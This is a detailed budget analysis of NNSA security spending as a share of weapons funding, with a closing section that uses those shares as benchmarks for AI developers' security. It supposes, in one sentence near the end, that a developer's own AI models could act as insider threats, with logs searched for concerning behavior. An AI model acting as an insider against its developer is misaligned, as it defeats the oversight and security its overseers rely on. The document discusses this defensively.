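The 4.5% figure is too high because it includes the customers' security money but not their projects. The 2.0% figure is too low because it includes their projects but not their security money. The best estimate of security's share of all Sandia's work is 2.5%. The same calculation for FY2025 gives 2.1% using Sandia's figure for its DOE funding and 2.3% using DOE's.

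Outside customers supply about a third of Sandia's money but pay 22% of its base security cost. If they paid in proportion to their funding, their share would be about $41 million instead of $26.9 million. Sandia may split the cost according to something other than dollars, such as hours worked, which would favor customers who spend heavily on equipment. Some of its DNS money also pays for security technology that other sites use, and Sandia's customers would have no reason to share that cost.

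### Costs in other accounts and programs

The next table lists the other main costs that DNS omits. Each omission lowers the narrow share.

| Cost | Who pays | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining cleanup-account security at Savannah River | DOE's cleanup account | $70.6 million in FY2026 |
| Security features of new buildings | The construction budget for each building | None |
| Federal security officials | NNSA's salaries account | None |
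| Counterintelligence | Probably a DOE account outside NNSA | None |
| Background investigations | Several accounts | No total |
| Protecting weapons from sabotage during design and production | Stockpile Management | $117.2 million in FY2026 |
| Security work in a site's overhead | All of the site's programs and customers | None |
| Staff time lost to security rules | The program each employee works for | None |

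**Construction.** DOE paid for one large construction project from the DNS budget, the West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12. The project received $54.0 million in FY2025, 5% of the DNS budget. DOE could have listed it under Infrastructure and Operations, as it does with the guard buildings it plans at Los Alamos. Security's share of the weapons budget would then have been 5.3% instead of 5.6%, and its share at Y-12 7.8% instead of 9.8%.

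Shrinking a protected area leaves less perimeter to watch, which may reduce the cost of guards and sensors for decades. Security's share of the budget rises as soon as the work is funded, then falls slowly if it produces savings.

DNS does not pay for security features inside new production buildings. Y-12's Uranium Processing Facility, which DOE expects to cost $10.35 billion, will take over work from a building that doesn't meet modern security standards. The new plant is meant to improve security, safety and efficiency, but DOE charges the whole project to Production Modernization.

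There is no clean way to separate the security part of construction costs, because a thick concrete wall may protect against earthquakes and radiation as well as intruders, and the plant would need walls in any case. As a rough illustration, the Uranium Processing Facility and the two pit production projects at Los Alamos and Savannah River received $2,244.6 million at their sites in FY2026. If we assume that security features accounted for 5% of that, they cost $112 million. Including them would raise the narrow share from 6.1% to 6.7%.

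**Federal staff.** NNSA's salaries account pays the federal officials who oversee site security. The Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses*, part of its FY2026 budget request, lists $555.0 million to support 2,003 staff. The FY2027 request was $577.1 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. DOE breaks down the FY2026 amount by office and type of expense, not by function, so the cost of security oversight is unknown.

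The cost of staff who work on security is probably modest. Pay and benefits average about $234,000 per person. If one in ten of the staff worked on security, they would cost about $47 million and raise security's share of the FY2026 budget from 6.1% to 6.3%.

As part of the Savannah River transfer, DOE also asked to move 38 federal positions at the site from the cleanup account to the salaries account. Some of the people in those positions presumably oversee security.

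DOE's FY2026 request moved the cost of background investigations for NNSA's federal staff and support contractors from the salaries account to DNS. The amount was $0.9 million, too little to affect security's share of the weapons budget. The secure transport program pays to process its own staff's clearances.

DOE's description of DNS covers clearance decisions and related administrative work, but doesn't mention the cost of investigating the roughly 60,000 people who work at the sites. DOE's central security office paid for these investigations in FY2002. If a central office still does, the cost falls outside Weapons Activities and grows with the workforce.

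**Counterintelligence.** DNS's list of duties doesn't include finding out whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited an employee. DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence is outside NNSA, so the cost is probably outside Weapons Activities too. DOE's budget tables for the weapons sites have no line for counterintelligence. This gap matters most at the laboratories, where information is a larger part of what needs protection.

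**Sabotage protection.** Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, NNSA's program to prevent tampering with weapons and production equipment, is also concentrated at sites where Defense Nuclear Security (DNS) is a small share of weapons funding. Sandia, Livermore, Los Alamos and Kansas City received 55% of the program's FY2026 money, compared with 31% of DNS money. Sandia received $21.8 million from the program. Counting that as security would raise security's share of the laboratory's weapons funding from 3.5% to 4.3%.

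**Transport.** The Secure Transportation Asset program pays for some intelligence analysts, and its FY2027 request includes more contractors for cybersecurity and other computing services. The broad share includes these costs because it covers the whole program. The middle share excludes them, so it slightly understates spending on cybersecurity.

### Staff time

Security also costs money when employees wait for a clearance, escort a visitor, or stop work after a classified document goes missing. The contractor charges their pay for this time to the weapons program or research project that employs them, so it appears in the Weapons Activities total but not in DNS.

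A laboratory may have to pay a new physicist for months during a clearance investigation, even though that person can't do classified work until it ends and the clearance is granted. No one publishes the amount spent this way. GAO found that the sites had trouble getting clearances for new staff on time, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear security agency needs more scientists, GAO says* (2005).

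In an extreme case, Los Alamos suspended most of its work in 2004 after safety and security problems. Its accounting system had no separate code for the time lost. GAO reported that in March 2006 NNSA told Los Alamos and six other contractor-run facilities to set up such codes before any future stand-down. The codes can track the cost of a stand-down, but not the few minutes a day that staff spend on locks, logs and separate computers.

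Those minutes could add up to more than any other hidden cost. If an employee costs a site $200,000 a year and loses one hour of a 40-hour week to security rules, the lost time across 60,000 people is worth $300 million a year, almost a quarter of DNS. Including it would raise the FY2026 share from 6.1% to 7.6%. Both assumptions could easily be off by a factor of two, and some of that time would go to similar procedures at any large employer.

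### Why the contractors' accounts are hard to add up

Security costs that two sites record under the same name may not be comparable. GAO explained in 2022 that federal Cost Accounting Standards require each contractor to treat its own costs consistently, but don't require different contractors to treat the same cost in the same way. A contractor can choose how many costs to charge directly to a program, how to group the remaining costs into pools, and how to divide each pool among its programs.

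Suppose two plants each receive $200 million for weapons work, including security. Each spends $10 million on guards and $2 million on repairing locks, lights and fences. The first plant charges all $12 million to DNS, while the second charges only the guards to DNS and puts the repairs in its general maintenance pool. Security's recorded share is 6% at the first plant and 5% at the second, although both plants have equally good protection and follow the rules.

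The same problem can arise at one site over time, because a contractor may change its method. A new company taking over a plant could make the security budget rise or fall without changing what the guards do.

GAO's *Department of Energy* (2005) compared how contractors classified support costs at the department's five largest laboratories. In 2013 GAO found that the contractors running NNSA's laboratories still used different methods.

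The closest parallel to security is the budget for running weapons facilities. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) examined a $1,163 million program that was supposed to keep NNSA's buildings ready for use. GAO found from site data that the sites also used other money for this purpose, so the full cost of running the facilities was likely well above the program's FY2009 request. The DNS budget could understate security costs in the same way, because it also funds a service that every program at a site needs.

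### What common reporting has and has not fixed

Congress tried to solve the problem in the FY2017 defense authorization act, which required NNSA to introduce common financial reporting by December 2020, as far as practicable. Each contractor now sorts its costs into NNSA's standard categories every month and submits them to a database, CostEX. Site managers use their own judgment to choose a category for each project.

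CostEX runs 64 automatic checks on the data and rejects any amount that differs from DOE's official accounts by more than one cent. These checks catch formatting errors and wrong totals, but not costs that a manager put in the wrong category. If a site records $1 million of security escorts as general site support, its total still matches DOE's accounts.

GAO's 2022 review found that NNSA had completed four of the seven steps needed for the new system. NNSA had not set goals for using the data, so some of its offices relied on it and others did not. The data also combined Y-12 and Pantex, because one contractor then ran both plants, so it could not show how much security cost at either one. The two plants together received about a third of DNS funding in FY2026. Pantex now has its own contractor.

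In 2023 GAO reported that most NNSA program offices did not regularly use the system's dashboards and that most still asked contractors for extra financial data. The 2023 review also listed the seven headings under which contractors report indirect costs:

- site support
- program office support
- general and administrative costs
- New Mexico's gross receipts tax
- the contractor's fee
- research that the laboratories and plants direct themselves
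- other costs.

The reporting system has no overhead category for security. A contractor that pays for security from overhead would probably report it under site support, mixed with unrelated services. The system can therefore show what a site charged to DNS but not how much security is in its overhead.

Five of the nine contractors that run DOE's science laboratories reported even less, putting all of their indirect costs under "other" in FY2022. This has little effect on the weapons figures, because NNSA's main weapons office sent only about 1% of its FY2021 obligations to contractors outside NNSA. It matters more when comparing security costs at a weapons laboratory with those at a science laboratory such as Lawrence Berkeley.

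DOE has since changed that rule. From 1 October 2025, it requires all its site contractors that work for NNSA to report their costs in CostEX every month, with indirect costs under the standard headings. GAO counted this as one of two recommendations that DOE and NNSA had fully carried out by July 2025. Of the 17 still open, NNSA had made some progress on nine and had not acted on the other eight.

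Two of the open recommendations deal directly with security costs. The first is that NNSA check how contractors sort their costs. By April 2025, NNSA had met with contractors at five of its eight sites to do this, but it had not scheduled a meeting for Pantex, where security accounts for a larger share of weapons funding than at most sites.

GAO also wants NNSA to include costs that cut across several programs in each program's total. NNSA officials decided this was infeasible because it would take too many people to track and update the figures. GAO disagreed and kept the recommendation open. Until NNSA reverses this decision, the system is unlikely to produce a full cost for security.

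### DOE's older reports on support costs

DOE once published figures that avoided much of this problem. Its functional cost reports sorted contractors' spending by purpose, including a category for safeguards and security. DOE counted both direct and indirect costs, regardless of who paid them, before contractors spread them as overhead. In principle, the category therefore included security paid for by outside customers or charged to a general pool.

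The Department of Energy's FY2008 *Support Cost By Functional Activity Summary Report* gives five years of costs for nine NNSA facilities. These facilities are the weapons sites other than Savannah River, plus two laboratories that design naval reactors.

| Fiscal year | Safeguards and security ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 440.3 | 8,777.0 | 5.0% |
| 2005 | 485.3 | 9,260.9 | 5.2% |
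| 2006 | 509.3 | 9,198.3 | 5.5% |
| 2007 | 492.6 | 9,171.5 | 5.4% |
| 2008 | 524.8 | 9,399.2 | 5.6% |

These shares are much lower than the 8.9% of Weapons Activities that Congress enacted for security in FY2004. Most of the difference comes from the functional report's larger total, which includes work for other agencies and for the Navy's reactor program. Dividing the enacted $553 million by that total gives 6.3%. The remaining 1.3 points come from the report's security amount, which is $113 million lower than the enacted amount.

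That is surprising, since the functional report should capture security costs that the budget line misses. The gap arises partly because the report counts construction separately and leaves out Savannah River and NNSA's headquarters. The report may also put cybersecurity under information services. Cybersecurity and construction together received $97.6 million in FY2002, so similar amounts in FY2004 would explain most of the gap.

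The functional reports therefore give no sign that sites were paying for large amounts of ordinary security work outside the security budget in FY2004. The reports are the best available evidence on how much security work the sites' overhead contains, and they suggest that the amount was small. They don't cover security features in new buildings, and they wouldn't normally include time that scientists lose to security rules, because scientists' pay counts as part of the work they were hired to do.

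The full FY2004 edition of the Department of Energy's *Support Cost By Functional Activity Report* warned that contractors had to use judgment in sorting their costs and that headquarters had not verified the results. DOE thought it might be impossible to get more than 90 to 95% of the data right. It considered the figures good enough for tracking one site over time, but not necessarily for comparing sites.

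The trend in security's share is therefore more reliable than its level. Security's share of costs at the nine facilities rose by about a ninth between FY2004 and FY2008. If its share of Weapons Activities grew at the same rate, it reached about 9.9% in FY2008. That fits the other signs that security's share peaked after FY2004.

According to the FY2004 edition, security costs at 28 DOE contractors, including many that don't work on weapons, grew by 50% between FY2000 and FY2004, from $471.2 million to $705.4 million. Security had the largest dollar increase of the 22 support categories, and DOE attributed the growth to the September 2001 attacks and the new emphasis on homeland security. Security's share of the contractors' total costs rose from about 3.3% to 3.9%.

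That edition has a separate chapter for each contractor, including those at Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and Pantex, which makes it a good starting point for reconstructing site-level costs in the early 2000s. Costs for later years are harder to reconstruct. In 2012 GAO reported that the sites' support costs since 2007 were not fully known. By 2013 DOE and NNSA were introducing a replacement, Institutional Cost Reporting, intended to standardize how the laboratories' costs were reported.

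## Audits and outside estimates of what security costs

Estimates of what security cost in FY2008 range from $525 million to about $1.5 billion, mostly because they count different sites and activities. The outside studies also include a figure for peak security spending after September 2001. DNS accounted for 12.2% of Weapons Activities in FY2008, twice its FY2026 share.

### GAO's series for 2001 to 2014

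GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014), an audit of NNSA's efforts to cut security costs and loosen requirements, gives the agency's own figures for its physical security budget in each of 14 years. The figures cover the same kinds of work as today's DNS line and generally leave out construction, cybersecurity and transport. The last column below shows them as a share of the Weapons Activities total for seven of those years.

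| Fiscal year | Physical security ($ million) | Share of Weapons Activities |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 359.7 | 7.3% |
| 2002 | 456.8 | 8.2% |
| 2003 | 480.3 | 8.1% |
| 2004 | 544.9 | 8.7% |
| 2005 | 616.0 | |
| 2006 | 666.7 | |
| 2007 | 656.7 | |
| 2008 | 728.0 | 11.6% |
| 2009 | 689.5 | |
| 2010 | 720.8 | |
| 2011 | 665.8 | |
| 2012 | 680.3 | 9.4% |
| 2013 | 643.3 | |
| 2014 | 665.0 | 8.5% |

The amounts in the table restate appropriations and are not a separate measurement of what the sites spent. For FY2001 and FY2002, they exactly equal DOE's final security totals minus cybersecurity and construction. The FY2014 amount equals the enacted funding for Defense Nuclear Security (DNS).

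The FY2004 figures don't match as well. DOE's early figure for the whole security line that year, including cybersecurity, was $553 million. Adding back about $29 million for the charge to outside customers leaves only $37 million for cybersecurity and construction together, though cybersecurity alone had received $88.0 million two years before. DOE published its figure before the fiscal year was half over, so GAO's later one is probably closer to the final budget. If so, security's FY2004 share was higher than 8.9%, and funding for guards and alarms kept growing after FY2002 instead of leveling off.

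The physical security budget doubled between FY2001 and FY2008, a rise of about two-thirds after inflation. Officials told GAO that much of the increase went to fixing weaknesses identified after the September 2001 attacks. DOE tightened its threat requirements several times, then relaxed some of them in 2008 after intelligence agencies revised their assessment of potential attackers. Sandia gave up its Category I nuclear material that year, and Livermore did so in 2012. By FY2014 the budget was 9% below its peak, or 17% after inflation.

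### The Carnegie study and the FY2008 peak

Schwartz and Choubey (2009) calculated in *Nuclear Security Spending*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the US spent at least $52.4 billion on nuclear weapons and related programs in FY2008. The study's broad definition of "nuclear security" includes missile defense, environmental cleanup, and the bombers and submarines themselves. Protecting NNSA's sites accounts for a small part of the total, with $765.2 million for DNS and $100.3 million for cybersecurity.

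Both amounts come from DOE's budget request for the following year, so the study isn't an independent check on the appropriation, but it includes all the figures needed to calculate the three shares for FY2008.

| | FY2008 | FY2014 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS ($ million) | 765.2 | 665.0 | 1,245.4 |
| Weapons Activities ($ million) | 6,297.5 | 7,781.0 | 20,378.0 |
| Narrow share | 12.2% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
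| Middle share | 13.7% | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Broad share | 17.1% | 12.7% | 10.1% |

The FY2008 account total is net of $86.5 million in leftover money from earlier years. Without that deduction, the narrow share is 12.0%.

The middle share of 13.7% is well above the roughly 11% that DOE had planned in early 2005. The growth in DOE's functional cost reports suggested 9.9%, which was too low. The decline since FY2008 is steeper than the one since FY2002, when the narrow share was 8.4%.

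The Carnegie study's DNS figure is $37.2 million higher than GAO's physical security figure for the same year, probably because DNS includes construction, which GAO generally left out.

Security's share is much smaller when measured against the cost of the whole nuclear arsenal. The $865.5 million for DNS and cybersecurity was 3.0% of the $29.1 billion that Schwartz and Choubey estimated for operating and maintaining the arsenal. This percentage understates the share spent on protection, because the Department of Defense also guards weapons and the study gives no total for its costs. The study does list some of them, including $65.3 million for vessels that escort ballistic missile submarines and $52.8 million for security equipment at the submarines' bases.

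Schwartz had edited *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution book on the costs of US nuclear weapons since 1940. The Carnegie study uses it for the costs of intelligence, dismantlement and cleanup, but not for the cost of guarding sites. When the book was published, security did not yet have its own budget line, and weapons sites paid their guards from overhead.

Estimates from that period could easily leave out security costs. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, put the direct cost of dismantling warheads at Pantex and Y-12 at $25 million in 1993. Schwartz and Choubey note that this amount excluded security, transport, maintenance and oversight.

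### Estimates for the whole department

The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported in *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2011) that physical security cost more than $1 billion a year, including nearly $700 million for a protective force of nearly 4,000. The office did not name a fiscal year or explain how it calculated these amounts.

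These amounts cover all of DOE, including its cleanup sites and science laboratories. NNSA's physical security budget was $665.8 million in FY2011, so it made up at most two-thirds of the department's total.

The two guard figures work out to about $175,000 per officer. The equivalent for NNSA in FY2026 is about $300,000, or 71% more. Consumer prices rose by 39% between 2011 and 2024, so inflation explains much of the increase but probably not all of it. NNSA's guards may also cost more than the DOE average because a larger share of them protect Category I material.

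The Office of Inspector General wanted DOE to look for savings in how it hired guards. Some guards worked for the contractor that ran the site, some for a subcontractor, and some for a separate company under its own contract with DOE, for a total of at least 25 contract arrangements. The options included one national contract, regional contracts, and making the guards federal employees. The Inspector General expected consolidation to bring economies of scale but did not estimate the savings.

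A footnote in the Carnegie study gives $1,267.5 million for "field security" in FY2008. This appears to be another department-wide figure, because the known parts fit within it. DNS and NNSA cybersecurity account for 68%, and the cleanup program's $259.3 million for safeguards and security for another 20%. That leaves $142.6 million for the science laboratories and everything else.

DOE's central security office received another $265.9 million, bringing the total to about $1,533 million. The total includes $37.5 million for security investigations, a cost that DNS seems to omit. If all the investigations had been for NNSA, they would have added 0.6 percentage points to the FY2008 narrow share, but NNSA's part was presumably smaller.

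An earlier audit by the Office of Inspector General, from 2003, projected that guard costs at a group of sites would exceed $251 million that year once the sites had filled all their positions. That was an increase of 67%, or about $100 million. Funding for guards in the weapons budget grew by only 36% from FY2001 to FY2002. The choice of sites, the later year, or the assumption of full staffing could explain the difference.

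### Where the estimates disagree

The next table puts the FY2008 figures side by side. The first row is from DOE's functional cost reports.

| Source | What it covers | FY2008 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| DOE functional cost report | Security costs at seven weapons sites and two naval reactor laboratories | 524.8 |
| GAO | NNSA physical security, generally without construction | 728.0 |
| Schwartz and Choubey | DNS | 765.2 |
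| Schwartz and Choubey | DNS and cybersecurity | 865.5 |
| Schwartz and Choubey | DNS, cybersecurity and secure transport | 1,077.0 |
| Schwartz and Choubey | Field security, apparently for all of DOE | 1,267.5 |
| Schwartz and Choubey | Field security and DOE's central security office | 1,533.3 |

The figures from the second row down differ because they cover different things. The Inspector General's "more than $1 billion" is also consistent with the $1,267.5 million, which includes cybersecurity and dates from a few years earlier.

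The $203 million gap between the first two rows is harder to explain. Cybersecurity and construction don't explain it, because GAO's figure excludes them too. Part of the gap is money that NNSA managed centrally, which the functional report did not cover. Headquarters and the Albuquerque offices received 14.5% of DNS funding in FY2026. The same share in FY2008 would be about $106 million, or about half the gap.

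The other half probably comes from differences in method. The functional report recorded costs as contractors had sorted them, while GAO used budgeted amounts. Contractors could have put some DNS-funded work, such as maintaining alarms, under a different heading. Roughly $100 million of the FY2008 security budget may therefore have paid for work that the sites classified as something else.

### Attempts to measure savings

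In 2011 and 2012, NNSA sent teams to six sites to look for security spending that exceeded its requirements. GAO reported that the teams identified about $53 million in possible savings during these "deep dives." That is about 8% of the FY2012 physical security budget. The sites did not make all of the cuts, and some officials and contractors objected that certain guard posts identified for cuts were critical.

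Los Alamos shows why the actual savings are hard to measure. Its contractor reported saving nearly $700,000 in FY2013 by following the recommendations. But another NNSA program decided it needed one of the guard posts the laboratory had agreed to eliminate and took over paying for it, so the security budget fell by more than the actual cost of security.

NNSA also increased the number of cost categories that sites use for security budgets from 30 to 41 and issued guidelines on what the security budget may pay for. In a few cases, the review teams told sites to start charging the security budget for work that other funds had covered. Small changes in the budget during these years may therefore reflect these accounting changes. The savings on equipment were minor, at $245,000 on 2,900 protective masks and another $279,000 expected on uniforms.

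Livermore produced a rare estimate of the staff time a security rule takes up. DOE required employees to lock classified documents in approved containers before leaving them for long, even inside a locked security area. A 2009 study at the laboratory concluded that dropping this requirement during the workday could prevent up to $48.5 million a year in lost productivity. After the change, the contractor estimated in 2013 that it was saving $16.2 million to $65.2 million a year, with an average of $36.9 million.

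The average for this one rule at one laboratory equals 5.7% of NNSA's entire physical security budget for FY2013. The evidence is weak because the contractor had an interest in lighter rules and officials said the effect was hard to measure. Still, even the low end makes it more plausible that lost staff time is one of the largest security costs outside DNS.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2003) shows that managers often lacked cost information, though it does not estimate the cost of security. DOE required contractors to compare costs and benefits, and to assess risk, before fixing a security problem. GAO examined 43 plans for such fixes, and fewer than a quarter included these analyses. One contractor spent about $150,000 on a fix even though it disputed that the problem existed.

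The same audit can be used to estimate the cost of federal security oversight, which NNSA pays from its salaries account. Site offices typically expected to have 10 to 14 security positions each. Seven offices of that size would have 70 to 98 security staff, costing about $16 million to $23 million at FY2026 pay and benefits. Including this cost would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the FY2026 narrow share, although the estimate leaves out security staff at headquarters.

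### Postponed replacement and the move from Argus to Caerus

An annual budget records when NNSA pays for equipment, not when the equipment wears out. Suppose a site has $200 million of alarms, cameras and access controls, evenly spread in age, and each item lasts 20 years. Replacing items as they wear out costs $10 million a year. If the site replaces nothing for ten years, its security budget is $10 million lower each year, but half the equipment is then past its design life, a backlog of $100 million. Clearing that backlog over the next five years while also making the normal replacements costs $30 million a year.

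The budget understates the cost of security for the first ten years and overstates it for the next five. The 15-year total is the same as if the site had replaced equipment steadily, provided that delaying replacement causes no extra expense. Delay often does add expense, because if a sensor fails and the site has to post a guard around the clock instead, the post costs roughly $1.3 million a year.

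NNSA is now paying for such replacements. It is moving from Argus, its old security system, to Caerus, and it funds smaller projects through the Security Infrastructure Revitalization Program. NNSA presumably has to keep Argus running at each site until Caerus is working there, so some costs overlap.

The long-term figures fit this pattern of delay and catching up.

| | FY2002 | FY2026 | Growth |
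|---|---|---|---|
| Protective forces ($ million) | 297.5 | 666.0 | 2.2 times |
| Physical security systems ($ million) | 51.0 | 235.4 | 4.6 times |
| Systems as a share of physical security | 11.2% | 18.9% | |

Spending on systems grew about twice as fast as spending on guards. Some of the growth went to new needs, such as defenses against drones, and some came from the transfer of security costs at Savannah River. The rest could mean that NNSA spent too little on replacing systems in earlier years.

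The DNS budget shows what NNSA spends on these systems, not the value of equipment overdue for replacement. If, for example, NNSA had let a $1,000 million replacement backlog build up evenly over ten years, it would have avoided spending $100 million a year. That is 1.3% of the FY2014 account but only 0.5% of the much larger FY2026 account. Correcting for such a backlog would raise the narrow share for FY2014 from 8.5% to 9.8%. It would lower the FY2026 share to the extent that current spending pays for replacements put off in earlier years. The correction would make the long decline in security's share slightly steeper.

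Sites can also lower their equipment costs permanently. GAO reported that, under rules NNSA adopted in 2010, some sites removed or switched off motion sensors they no longer needed to protect classified information. A site that removes a sensor no longer has to test, maintain or replace it. Leaving an old sensor in place only delays the cost of replacing it, but both choices look like savings in that year's budget.

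In 2007 GAO reported that officials at the federal office overseeing Los Alamos said the office had received no money to train its security staff in FY2006.

Late construction has a similar effect. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost overruns on NNSA's major construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion in its 2023 assessment to $4.8 billion by June 2025, and delays from 9 years to 30. The audit is not about security, but when a replacement building is late, NNSA has to keep guarding the old one. The overruns also enlarge the weapons budget, which lowers security's share of it. At $4.8 billion, they are almost four times the FY2026 budget for DNS.

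## Using the share as a benchmark for AI developers

The NNSA spending that most resembles an AI developer's security budget was $513 million in FY2026, or 2.5% of Weapons Activities. The narrow share of 6.1% is a poor match because more than half of DNS pays for armed guards, largely to stop theft or sabotage of nuclear material.

AI developers and the weapons laboratories both hold secrets that foreign governments would like to steal. A developer's most valuable secrets are its research methods and its model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's safeguards. Few organizations that face state spies publish what they spend on stopping them. DOE has published its security spending at the weapons sites for about 25 years, so their budget is a natural place to look for a benchmark.

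AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) compares a possible government AI project with wartime Los Alamos. It covers armed guards, sealed buildings and background checks but gives no budget share. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, an essay urging tighter security at AI companies, cites the infiltration of an atomic weapons program with no connection to outside networks as one example of what state attackers can do. RAND, a research organization, looked for lessons in the security rules for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries.

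These comparisons mostly concern methods and rules. The closest thing to a numerical target came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which once expected 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security. That is a share of staff, not spending, and Anthropic did not tie it to the weapons sites.

### How well the parts match

| NNSA spending | FY2026 ($ million) | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer |
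|---|---|---|
| Protective forces | 666.0 | Guards at offices and data centers |
| Cybersecurity | 356.6 | Network, cloud and device security |
| Physical security systems | 235.4 | Locks, cameras and door controls |
| Security program operations and planning | 123.4 | Risk assessments, audits and test attacks |
| Information security | 80.0 | Control of secret documents; sweeps for listening devices |
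| Personnel security | 76.8 | Background checks and insider-threat programs |
| Nuclear material control and accountability | 63.8 | Monitoring of access to weights |

Guards are the largest item in the nuclear security budget but the least applicable to AI developers, because a thief has to carry plutonium out of a building but can copy model weights from another country. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic described six ways attackers might reach its weights. Five are through employees' devices, software suppliers, cloud services, user accounts and outgoing data. The sixth is physical, which means breaking into offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, and coercing employees.

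Physical protection still matters. The strictest arrangement that AI Frontiers describes would keep the weights in fortress-like data centers with armed guards. But guarding the data center doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere, and according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' hardware.

Nuclear material accounting can detect theft because missing plutonium leaves the inventory short, but copying an AI model's weights leaves the original file in place. Anthropic has therefore begun to use a different method for the same purpose, limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and an attacker can send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm. Copying them would take 23 days, which gives the company time to notice.

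Information and personnel security match better, because research secrets leak through people. In a separate report, RAND described these secrets as far harder to contain than weights, since they exist in code, documents, conversations and employees' heads. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to introduce clearance levels for its staff and sweep its offices for surveillance devices. DNS pays for both kinds of work at the weapons sites.

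An AI developer's security budget might understate the burden of government-style vetting. By one count that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of top AI researchers originally come from China, and full background checks on many of them might be impossible. Being unable to hire those researchers would then hurt the developer more than paying for the vetting.

Some of a developer's risks have no counterpart at a weapons site. Customers constantly connect to its AI models over the internet. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing weights, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to give customers this access and be sure that nobody can extract the weights. The developer's own models are another risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes them among possible insider threats and sets out a plan to search the company's development logs for concerning behavior by people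 or AI systems. A developer could reasonably count that work as either security or safety research.

### A closer measure

Adding up information security, personnel security and cybersecurity gives a figure for protecting secrets and computers that excludes guards and fences. The recent amounts come from the Department of Energy's FY2027 budget request, and the FY2002 amounts from its earlier requests.

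| | FY2002 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security ($ million) | 20.1 | 72.1 | 80.0 | 62.3 |
| Personnel security ($ million) | 19.7 | 63.6 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| Cybersecurity ($ million) | 88.0 | 331.1 | 356.6 | 449.6 |
| Total ($ million) | 127.8 | 466.7 | 513.4 | 594.9 |
| Share of Weapons Activities | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

This share was almost the same in FY2002 and FY2026, while the narrow share fell from 8.4% to 6.1%. It is therefore a somewhat better benchmark, because it depends less on the year chosen. It isn't always steady, though, and was only 1.3% in FY2001, before the emergency money for cybersecurity.

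The FY2027 request would cut information security by 22% while raising cybersecurity by 26%. DOE doesn't mention the cut in its explanation of the Defense Nuclear Security changes. The cut may reflect a shift from protecting paper to protecting networks, or only a change in how the sites categorize their costs.

The 2.5% leaves out the physical protection of secrets, such as guards outside a vault of warhead designs, which the budget counts under protective forces. It also leaves out counterintelligence, the extra cost of building a classified computer network, and security planning and testing. Adding planning and testing would raise the share to 3.1%. But the 2.5% does include some spending that protects nuclear material, such as fitness checks on staff who handle it.

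Livermore, Sandia and Kansas City hold no Category I nuclear material, so their spending can serve as a benchmark that includes guards. DNS accounted for 3.6% of their combined weapons funding in FY2026. Adding cybersecurity brings the total to about 5%, if it makes up 52% of their computing funding, as it does across NNSA. For an organization whose main assets are secrets, 2.5% to 5% is a more sensible range than the narrow share of 6.1% or the broad share of 10.1%.

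### What the percentages mean for a $20 billion company

Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year, including $14 billion on computing. The remaining $6 billion pays for staff, offices, data and everything else. The next table applies three percentages to both totals: the 2.5% measure, a figure close to the narrow share, and one close to Pantex's share.

| Percentage | Applied to all spending | Applied to spending without computing |
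|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $500 million | $150 million |
| 6% | $1,200 million | $360 million |
| 15% | $3,000 million | $900 million |

The resulting amounts range from $150 million to $3 billion. Leaving out computing divides each of them by 3.3, a bigger change than moving from 6% to 2.5%. A developer that leaves out computing could therefore announce that it spends 6% on security, "like a nuclear weapons lab", and spend less than a competitor that includes computing and reports 2.5%.

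Computing costs can also grow without giving the developer more to protect. If this developer doubles its computing to $28 billion, its total spending rises to $34 billion. A 2.5% share would then be $850 million, even if the company had the same staff and offices and one set of weights to guard. If it kept security spending at $500 million, the share would fall to 1.5%.

Large construction projects also lower security's share of the weapons budget, but by less. In FY2026 the projects that DOE lists separately at the eight sites, together with Y-12's lithium plant, came to about $2.6 billion, or 13% of Weapons Activities. Excluding them raises the narrow share from 6.1% to 7.0% and the 2.5% measure to 2.9%. Savannah River, where most of the weapons funding went to construction, is closer to the invented developer.

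Spending on computing is harder to exclude than spending on construction, for two reasons. The first is that computing is a recurring expense. DOE plans a complex at Sandia, called CREST, for testing whether weapon parts survive radiation. The department expects it to cost $2.8 billion and last 50 years, or $56 million per year of use. AI chips become obsolete within several years, so a developer has to keep buying or renting them. The second is that a data center may hold model weights from the day it opens, whereas a plutonium building holds no plutonium while it is unfinished.

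Even so, spending without computing is probably the better basis for a comparison with NNSA. Weapons Activities spending is about $340,000 for each person at the sites. If the invented developer has 5,000 employees, it spends $4 million per employee in total, or $1.2 million without computing. The figure without computing is still well above NNSA's, but it is less than four times as large, while the total is about 12 times as large.

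The developer would still have to show separately what it spends to protect its data centers. That is difficult when it rents them, because the cloud company pays the guards and recovers the cost in its prices. Anthropic requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent security controls, and some of the cost of those controls presumably ends up in its computing bill. The weapons sites' overhead similarly hid security costs before FY2001.

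### Measures without a budget total

Dividing security spending by the number of people protected avoids the problem of computing costs. DNS protected more than 60,000 people in FY2026, so the amounts per person below, which are based on 60,000, are slightly too high. The last column applies each amount to a developer with 5,000 employees.

| NNSA spending, FY2026 | Per person protected | For 5,000 employees |
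|---|---|---|
| DNS | $20,800 | $104 million |
| DNS and cybersecurity | $26,700 | $134 million |
| Information security, personnel security and cybersecurity | $8,600 | $43 million |

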